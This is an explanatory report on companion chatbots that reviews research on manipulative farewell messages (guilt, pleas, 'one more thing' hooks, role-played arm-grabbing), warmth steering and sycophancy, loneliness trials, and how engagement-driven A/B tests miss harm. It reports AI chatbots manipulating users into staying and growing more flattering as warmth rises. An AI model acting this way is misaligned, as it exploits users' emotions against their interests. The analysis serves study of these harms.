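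Comparing the other messages with a plain goodbye may also overstate the effect of manipulation. "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer, while the other messages contain a question, a plea or a promise of more. The researchers did not test a friendly question such as "Any plans for tonight?", which might also have kept people for a minute, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much from giving people something to reply to.

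### Staying while saying they were leaving

The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, 50 for each tactic. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants answered politely, 31% carried on out of curiosity and 15% reacted badly, and some fell into more than one group.

Much of the extra engagement was people repeating their goodbyes. The premature exit and emotional neglect tactics each produced just under one further message on average, about enough for a second goodbye. After Jessie pleaded not to be left alone again, one participant offered reassurance and then wrote "You take care of yourself too". Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening. Others were less patient ("I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol"). Counting messages scores all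 of these replies as equally successful.

Everyone in the sample who replied to the hook showed curiosity, typically by asking what the one more thing was. Only 4% reacted badly to the hook, compared with 33% for restraint.

### Curiosity, anger and what the ratings leave unexplained

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when Jessie's reply appeared, and how inclined they had felt to enjoy more conversation. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which multiplies an estimate of how much a message changes a feeling by an estimate of how strongly that feeling is associated with staying in the chat among people who got the same message. The product is meant to measure how much of the message's effect on staying occurs through that feeling.

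Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger accounted for part of every tactic's effect on messages and words, but not on time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for a detectable part of any effect. The result for guilt may not extend to people with real attachments, since participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who half believes their companion of a year gets lonely might feel a great deal of guilt.

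A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the hook and the plain goodbye, after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hook worked equally well after both, so it needs very little rapport. Both chats are short for a companion app, and the experiment can't show what happens after months of use. People who got the hook rated their enjoyment of continuing no higher than people who got the plain goodbye (57 and 58 out of 100 after the longer chat). These ratings are better evidence than the mediation analysis that enjoyment was not why they stayed.

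Curiosity rose from 52 to 68, but each extra point went with only about 0.4 seconds more in the chat, so curiosity accounts for roughly 6 seconds of the added time. If the hook's total effect was close to the 82 seconds of the first experiment, the curiosity ratings explain less than a tenth of it. People gave their ratings afterwards, once they knew what Jessie had wanted to say, which may have weakened the measured link. Or perhaps most people simply answer when somebody says they have one more thing to say. The politeness in the transcripts suggests this, but none of the four rating scales measured politeness.

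### What the tactics could cost a company

One participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where people called the chatbot clingy and possessive and compared it with former partners. That prompted a third experiment, on the risks to companies. The researchers showed 1,137 people a single farewell exchange from an imaginary app and asked, on scales from 0 to 100, whether they would stop using the app or speak badly of it, and whether the company should be liable. The first column repeats the times from the experiment with Jessie.

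| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it | Company should be liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Restraint | 63 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

Restraint and emotional neglect scored badly on every measure, and they made people about twice as likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Pressure to respond raised the intention to leave and to complain. Premature exit raised only perceived liability, and the hook had no statistically significant effect on any of these scores. The liability scores call for some caution, since people gave the company 58 out of 100 even when its chatbot had just said "Okay. That's all for now."

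A company that looked only at session length would choose restraint messages over a plain goodbye, because they keep people 47 seconds longer. If those messages also raised monthly subscriber churn from 10% to 12%, the lifetime value of a $9.99-a-month subscriber would fall from $99.90 to about $83. A week-long A/B test would detect the longer sessions but could easily miss the cancellations, most of which would come later.

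Tracking churn as well would probably eliminate the arm-grabbing messages but not the hook, which had the largest effect on engagement and did the company no measurable harm. The paper's abstract obscures this difference by implying that all the tactics that extend use also raise the risks. De Freitas suggested to the Harvard Gazette that companies might consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". This follows from the data as business advice, but it leaves users with the tactic they are least likely to resist.

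In Karpas's interview, De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting the hook's manipulation. In his own data, however, people rated the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though this didn't make them want to leave the app. According to the HBS AI Institute announcement, people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay because they are curious, so noticing the manipulation offers some protection.

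These results show only what people said they would do after reading one exchange from an app they had never used. Someone attached to a companion might find "Please don't leave" touching, or might tolerate it for months. The hook could also become less effective by the tenth evening, especially if what the companion promises to say is never worth hearing. Jessie used the hook once per person, and nobody has published a test of the same messages with real subscribers over weeks.

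### Trained, written or picked up from fiction

De Freitas and colleagues do not know where the behaviour comes from. They list training, developers' instructions and unplanned side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes, and leave the question to future work. Elsewhere they are less careful, writing that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells. The audit shows that new users receive these messages within minutes, but this default may exist without anyone having chosen it. Online role-players conventionally write actions between asterisks, such as grabbing someone's arm, and a model trained on enough role-play could produce the gesture unprompted.

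Engagement training alone doesn't easily explain Chai's result. Of the six companies, only Chai is known to have scored replies by whether the user sent at least two more messages, and the hook drew an average of 3.6 more. Chai's characters should therefore have been among the most likely to delay goodbyes, but they had the lowest rate of the five. The researchers reached Chai through a programming interface instead of the app, and Chai had been changing its training methods, so the result may not reflect what its users saw. Advertising doesn't explain the ranking either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts.

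On PolyBuzz and Talkie, the choice of characters may matter more than the model's training. The researchers chose from the popular characters the apps displayed. If an app promotes the characters people chat with most, and clingy characters keep people chatting longer, the app will end up promoting clingy characters without any change to the model.

Training can also make a chatbot say goodbye more often, as happened when Meta rewarded its assistant for heart reactions. A company that found its app delaying goodbyes could presumably remove the behavior through training or instructions. But if it judged the change by session length, the shorter goodbyes would appear as a loss in an A/B test.

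## Effects on users over weeks and months

The people whom the chatbot Jessie kept talking for an extra minute had started using it only 15 minutes earlier. A companion-app user may talk to the app every evening for a year, and any effect on loneliness, sleep or friendships would take time to build up.

In some longer studies, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots or different amounts of use, as a company does in an A/B test. In others, they observe what people choose to do, and the results, like those of the Gallup survey, cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Some papers contain both kinds of evidence, and it is easy to quote a correlation from a randomised trial as if the trial had established a cause.

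### A chatbot with a dial for warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the main study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to a chatbot once and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

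The researchers used a steering vector to vary the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claimed feelings, jokes, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user, while keeping the chatbot otherwise the same. Written instructions would have been easier, but a user can often talk a chatbot out of following them.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and between layers it represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers added to the model's own numbers at one layer:

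h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's original list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values produce relationship-seeking behavior, and negative values make the model colder and more formal.

To find v, the researchers trained it on nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. The algorithm repeatedly set d to +1 or −1 at random and shifted the model's numbers by dv. If G(r) is the resulting change in the log-probability of reply r, training adjusted v to minimise

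−log σ( dβ [G(warm) − G(cold)] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model departs from the original. When d is +1, this rewards a vector that makes the warm reply more likely. When d is −1, it rewards one whose subtraction makes the cold reply more likely. The same list of numbers therefore works in both directions.

Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, it hardly changed, whereas chatbots given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

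Raising the model's warmth setting (λ) also raised its score on sycophancy tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ, but its warmer versions were probably more flattering too, so the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

Each participant kept one setting for the whole month. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

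### Liking faded and attachment grew

The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking settings and the two relationship-avoiding ones. All scales in the table run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Lead of the relationship-seeking versions, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (no clear difference) |
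| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Relying on it | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal matters | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

The warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement ratings is an average over the month. The lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose scores fell by 0.17 points a session, and the other half came from people getting used to the cold ones, whose scores rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings showed no such change.

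Attachment, by contrast, rose in all groups, by about 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with the warmer versions. The researchers measured it by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and call this "separation distress", which is a strong name for it. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some may have been sorry that a pleasant, paid study was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed it. But the study was also ending for people with cold chatbots, so this cannot explain the 6-point gap.

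At the end of the study, the researchers said they were shutting the servers down and offered participants a last conversation to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time. After a month of use, 44% accepted, compared with roughly 28% of people who had talked to the chatbot once, a difference of about two to one in the odds. Warmth had a less consistent effect here. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but people with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and 16% of that group who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards.

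Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. Relationship-seeking made no clear difference to emotional health (estimated effect 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. The trial was large enough for these results to make a sizeable average benefit or harm unlikely. People felt a little better, by 2.5 points, straight after talking to the warm versions, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

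The choice of topic had a small effect on emotional health. People who spent the month discussing emotional and personal matters ended 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because the emotional group's emotional health was about the same as that of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group's was better. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-conversation studies.

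Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory did not change their enjoyment or wellbeing, which is surprising given how much users of companion apps value memory. Warmth may partly substitute for it, because even without memory the relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones.

Ratings, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 and put the median 2025 model at about 0.28 on the same scale, not far from the peak. A company that tuned warmth to make its chatbot more engaging would tend to settle near the level that also produced the most attachment.

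These leads are measured against deliberately cold chatbots, which few companies would sell. An app developer is more likely to be choosing between an ordinary chatbot and a warmer one, and switching to the warmer one would probably have smaller effects than those in the table.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers separate "liking", the pleasure a person gets from something, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but wanting can continue after liking ends, as when someone keeps opening a phone game that stopped being fun weeks ago. A company that counts return visits would record wanting, whether or not users still liked the product.

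Kirk and colleagues drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for wanting. They based liking on how likeable and engaging the chatbot seemed after each session, and wanting on the weekly sadness rating. They then grouped participants by whether each line went up or down.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
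| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

The study describes the last group as showing signals of dependency formation, but it would be wrong to read the 23% as a rate of addiction. The group's criteria are loose enough to include someone whose liking fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly, even if she never thought about the chatbot between sessions. The trend line for wanting is also based on four weekly answers, the last given just before people lost access.

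Comparing the groups is more informative than the overall share, because the same loose definition applies to both. The number needed to harm was 23, meaning that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The two groups' rates therefore differed by about 4.3 percentage points (1 divided by 23). Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%, so most people who showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot would have been expected to show it with a relationship-avoiding one too.

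The evidence for even this difference is modest. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold. The effect was clearer where the trial came closest to a companion app. One extra person in 11 showed the pattern when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to political conversations with a cold one.

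The trial did not measure whether warmth makes people come back voluntarily. Participants had a timetable, earned £12 an hour and received bonuses for completing weeks, and 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session. These conditions kept use similar across groups, which makes the other comparisons easier to interpret. But they also meant that nobody could drift from ten minutes a day to three hours, which is the behaviour that worries critics most. The extra interest in future companionship is a stated intention, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether people acted on it.

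### ChatGPT every day for four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people had more freedom to choose how much they talked. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

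The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. Participants were also assigned to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, or anything they chose. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

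The format clearly affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16, which is 42% more than text users. The current version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on wellbeing, so the results don't show whether the extra time was good or bad for users.

The first version, from March 2025, reported that people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that this advantage faded with heavy use. But those figures were adjusted for time spent, which the voices had changed. If a lively voice keeps ordinary users talking for six minutes, the adjustment compares them with text users who also talked for six minutes and were unusually keen. The groups are then no longer alike, and the benefit of random assignment is partly lost.

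Across all conditions, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers controlled for their starting scores. This correlation is the finding that newspapers and later papers usually repeat.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start may not be enough. Suppose 20 of 100 participants go through a break-up in the second week. Their loneliness rises by one point on the four-point scale, they start talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of 5, and talking lowers their loneliness by 0.3 points. They finish as the heaviest users and 0.7 points lonelier than they began, although the chatbot helped them. The adjustment misses the effect of the break-up, which happened after loneliness was first measured. In the real data, however, long conversations may have increased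 loneliness by replacing evenings with friends.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no group without a chatbot to show whether these changes would have happened anyway, for instance because of the season.

In a linked study, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some users. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the vast majority of conversations showed no signs of empathy, affection or support. Emotional use made up a large share of activity only among a small group of heavy voice users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. The researchers warn that platform-wide averages may not reveal what happens to this group. Both studies excluded people who said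 they were under 18, and the findings may not carry over to apps that people install for companionship.

### Evidence that companions help

The best-known evidence of benefit is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues. According to the gamification designer Yu-kai Chou, in *AI Companion Apps, Loneliness, and the Way Back to Humans*, a 15-minute conversation with an AI companion reduced people's momentary loneliness by about 20 percentage points. Talking to a human stranger reduced it by 19, and watching YouTube videos reduced it much less. In a week-long study, people who used a companion every day reported loneliness about 16 points lower than people who had no interaction. Feeling heard was the explanation that best fitted the data.

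This is a large effect, and the comparisons with a stranger and with videos show that not just any pastime would work as well. For someone like Lena, alone in a new city at ten in the evening, feeling much less lonely for a while is worth something even if it doesn't change the following month.

It is less clear whether the relief adds up over time. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) followed 296 first-term university students for two weeks. Every day, participants texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted with a bot called Sam, or wrote a short journal entry. The researchers used relationship science to design Sam as a consistently supportive friend.

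UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot, Sam, helped no more than journaling. The paper's lead author said the team had thought the chatbot might help as much as the other student. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among those with a human partner.

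Chou also reports that the students felt about as close to Sam as the others felt to their human partners. A company that measured emotional resonance by asking users how close they felt would have rated the bot and the humans about equally, and missed that only the human partners reduced loneliness.

The human partner had an advantage that no chatbot could match, because two first-years at the same university can meet for coffee, and each may be glad to have helped the other. The trial supports pairing up new students at a university, but it is weaker evidence about people who would have nobody to talk to at midnight without a chatbot.

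*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 paper, summarises another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

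Chatbots built for treatment have done better. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) reports that in a 12-week trial, distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform ended with lower anxiety scores than those in face-to-face group therapy. Students who felt a stronger working bond with the software tended to use it more, and this was indirectly linked to improvement. A bond with a chatbot can apparently accompany recovery as well as dependence. The investigators see the software mainly as an addition to other care or an early step before it, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

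Some reported benefits are important but too rare for trials of this size to detect. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, and 3%, or about 30 people, credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports without a comparison group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the app. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss them while taking individual reports of harm seriously.

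### Following Character.AI users

Trials usually give people a chatbot that the researchers chose. To learn about people who sought out a companion themselves, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI (*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, Nature Human Behaviour, 2026).

Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Researchers who ask only for the main reason will therefore miss many people who have such a bond.

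People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, by 0.48 on the study's scale. This was about the same as the gap between single people and everyone else (0.47). But heavier use in general went with higher wellbeing. When Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use by asking people their main reason for using the app, its link with low wellbeing was stronger among those who used the app intensively or confided in it a lot. Neither pattern was clear when they identified companionship use from people's own descriptions.

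People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship. The researchers found no sign that companion use was associated with better wellbeing among people with few friends, as it might be if companions made up for missing friends. Their data were precise enough to suggest that any such difference was small.

Participants answered the survey only once, so the paper states that it cannot establish cause and effect. Stanford University (2026) was less careful when it described the study. It told readers that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", although the survey did not record how anyone felt beforehand.

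*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides limited evidence from a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom were surveyed again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, but those who had used it for companionship or confided in it were not. This is surprising if emotional bonds are what keep people on an app. However, a year later, the intensive users were using it more for companionship and disclosing more to it, so for some people an emotional bond may develop after heavy use.

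How people used the app at the start was linked to their wellbeing a year later only indirectly. Heavy early users tended to be heavy users later, heavy later users spent less time with people in person, and users who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. These indirect links were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so the pattern could arise either because app use crowded out friends or because people lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to the app.

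Chou describes a larger study by Folk and Dunn, which followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. Lonelier people later used social chatbots more, and people who increased their use were later lonelier. If both effects are real, loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other. Because the study tracked which change came first, it supports this better than a single survey could, but another cause, such as losing a job, might still raise chatbot use first and loneliness afterwards.

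People also carry their expectations from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users and had 110 of them start weekly conversations with Study Bot, a plain chatbot that wasn't designed to be a friend. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People who are already used to companions may therefore bond quickly with a new chatbot, but a 15-minute experiment like those with Jessie would end before that happened.

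### Taking the chatbot away

If chatbots replace time with other people, those who stop using them should socialize more. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software to block more than thirty such services.

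People who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who went without it for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more contact with people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 participants answered that survey. Going without AI had no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or hours worked.

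This is odd because few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. About four in five had used AI for social purposes, but productivity was the most frequent use for 84%, and relationships or personal reflection made up only about 3% of conversation topics. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. A chatbot can apparently displace a little human contact even when people use it mostly for practical tasks.

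The participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to limit this. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Nobody has run this trial with devoted companion users. The effect on them could be larger, or they might miss the chatbot and feel lonelier.

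### Why the results differ

The randomised results on loneliness look contradictory until one lines up how long each study lasted and what it compared.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Before and after a chat | Much lower afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues | One week | No interaction | Lower with a companion |
| Li and colleagues | Two weeks | A journal, or a human partner | Lower only with the human |
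| The word-game trial | Three weeks | Word games | No overall difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other formats and topics | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | A colder chatbot | No clear difference, as part of social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | A one-day break from AI | Slightly lower without AI |

The shortest studies measured how lonely people felt at that moment, while longer ones typically use questionnaires about a person's life in general. Someone could feel better for an hour every evening and still truthfully report that she had nobody to turn to. Temporary relief can still be useful, but a company that advertises a cure for loneliness based on a 15-minute study is claiming more than it has tested.

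The studies also made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot was no better for wellbeing than a cold one, but both could still have been better than nothing. The trial by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because neither Sam nor the journal reduced loneliness. But every group had a daily task, so the trial can't show whether loneliness might have risen during the first term without one.

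The samples also differ in whether participants had other company. New students could spend an hour with any of hundreds of possible friends instead of a chatbot, while a housebound man may have nobody else to talk to. Lonely people with few alternatives might gain more from a companion than the averages suggest, or become more dependent on it, and the trials were not designed to find out which.

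An average can also hide severe effects on a few people. Chou cites an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, but it would be only about three of the 1,996 people who talked to the chatbot in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

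## Why product tests miss harm and what else could be measured

A company with millions of users can run far larger experiments than a university. Its A/B tests could reveal a lot about how companion apps affect people, but they mostly measure how much people use the product.

Suppose a team is choosing between several versions of a chatbot. Let M(a) be the measured use of version a, such as day-30 retention, and let U(a) be its full effect on people:

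U(a) = C(a) + D(a) + O(a)

C is what users get from the chat while it lasts. D covers effects that appear later, such as a growing attachment, and O covers effects outside the app, including those on people who have never used it. The team releases the version with the highest measured use:

a* = argmax M(a)

This is also the best version for people if the same version scores highest on both M and U. M depends heavily on C, because few people return to a chat they dislike. M responds late or weakly to D and O, and sometimes in the wrong direction, since someone who has lost touch with her friends may open the app more often. The figures below are invented, and the units of benefit are arbitrary.

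| Version | Day-30 retention | During the chat (C) | Later (D) | Outside the app (O) | Total (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Funnier | 11% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Needier | 13% | 6 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The team releases the needier version, which is the worst of the three for users. The retention figures are accurate, and no one on the team has to intend harm for this to happen.

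### People who stay longer than they want to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed mathematically how a company can mistake heavy use for satisfaction even if it only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because guests keep emptying it. The guests may love the crisps, or they may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The model describes social media feeds, but it also applies to a chat if each exchange of messages counts as one item.

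In the model, a user has two selves. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. "System 1" is impulsive. After each item, system 1 takes over with probability p, and she carries on without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. She also has a probability q of still having something to gain from another item. While she does, each item is worth v to her on average, and after that it is worth nothing. With every item, she also gives up W, the value of whatever she could be doing instead.

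Her session therefore has a useful phase, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings her v − W per item. Once she has had enough, she carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 foresees this and she does not open the app at all.

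With the invented values W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the useful phase lasts 10 exchanges and is worth 5 in total.

| Moreishness (p) | Exchanges per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a team raised p in small steps, sessions would lengthen from 10 exchanges to 15, and then the user would quit entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when a company can change only p, the level of p that produces the longest sessions leaves users with a net value of exactly zero.

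The company could also have reached 14 exchanges by making the chat interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q at about 0.93, sessions are just as long but are worth 7 to the user instead of 1. A company that measures only session length cannot tell the two cases apart.

In practice, the same change often makes a chat both more enjoyable and harder to leave, as a warmer character might. Suppose v rises steadily with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 1.9 as p approaches 1. The user then does best at p = 0.5, where a session lasts 11 exchanges and is worth 6. Sessions are longest at p of about 0.9, where they last 18.6 exchanges and are worth nothing. As p increases, length and value rise together at first, so a company's early tests and its users' early reactions would both look good.

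If the most engaging version is not the best one for users, the model has only two explanations. Either that version is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. XiaoIce's small talk before telling someone the time could lengthen a session in either way. Engagement is a good guide to what is best for users when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable.

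### Whether coming back proves value

Retention shows that users expect an app to be better than nothing, but not that a new version is better than the old one. In the model, System 2 decides whether to open the app, so a user returns only if she expects to gain something overall. She returns just as reliably when a session is worth 1 as when it is worth 5. This only partly supports the argument companies often make for retention as a target, that people would not return to something that did them no good.

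Real users have different alternatives, so some would leave as the product became less valuable to them, and lower retention would reflect part of that loss. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues advise companies to track how many people use a product as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions among fewer people suggest that the product is like junk food, which people keep consuming even when it does them little good.

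The argument is weaker still for companion apps. In the model, the user decides calmly whether to start a session, but a notification saying that a character misses her can set off an impulsive visit. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos embedded in other sites, which people start watching without having decided to visit the platform.

The model also holds W fixed. For a companion user, W includes an evening with friends, so W falls if those friendships lapse. At p = 0.85, the user in the table stays away because her evenings are worth more without the app. If W drops from 1 to 0.8, a session becomes worth about 2.5 more than the alternative, and she starts coming back. The company counts her as a user won back, although the app has not improved and her life has got worse.

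*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) offers a more hopeful result. It models a platform that repeatedly suggests items to a user. The policy that maximised engagement left users with much less benefit than they could have had, but a policy designed to benefit them came close to the maximum for both engagement and benefit. If real products behave like this, a company could do much better by its users and lose very little engagement, though it would still need a way to learn what benefits them.

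### Why a rare harm disappears in a test

Suppose a company gives 10,000 new users the current chatbot and 10,000 a new one, and day-30 retention rises from 10% to 13%, about the relative gain that Chai reported. The standard error measures how much the gap between the groups would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of users in each group. The standard error is 0.45 percentage points, so the 3-point gain is about 6.7 standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be due to chance.

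Suppose the new chatbot also raises the rate of some serious harm from 0.15% to 0.20%. On average, the old chatbot's group would have 15 cases and the new chatbot's group 20. The gap of 0.05 percentage points is about 0.85 standard errors, well within the range of chance. A test of this size would detect the increase about one time in eight. In roughly one test in five, the new chatbot's group would have no more cases than the old one's.

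Statisticians often aim for 80% power, meaning that a test would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of users needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The test size needed to detect this harm is about 110,000, eleven times the size of a test that had already given a clear answer on retention. If the company releases the new chatbot to 10 million people, the undetected increase would mean 5,000 more people harmed.

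A small app may never have 220,000 new users for one test. That number is about 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so sample size is not much of an excuse for the largest companies. They would find it harder to identify real cases. An automated classifier that catches 80% of real cases but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag about 62 people in one group of 10,000 and 66 in the other, and most would be false alarms. The company would then need about 630,000 users per group.

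### Who and what the tests leave out

The most obvious gap is the length of the tests. Meta tested its social chatbots for a week at a time, but Kirk and colleagues associated dependency with a pattern that emerged over four weeks, in which people liked a chatbot less but felt sadder about losing it. A/B tests also usually compare a new version only with the current one. Twenty successive versions could each be slightly needier than the last and still pass, without anyone comparing the twentieth with the first.

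An app can look better when unhappy users leave. Suppose 900 users would rate it four stars and 100 would rate it one star, for an average of 3.7. If those 100 users delete it before the next survey, the average rises to 4.0. A user who stays because she cannot stop also counts as loyal, and Lena's late nights improved most of her metrics.

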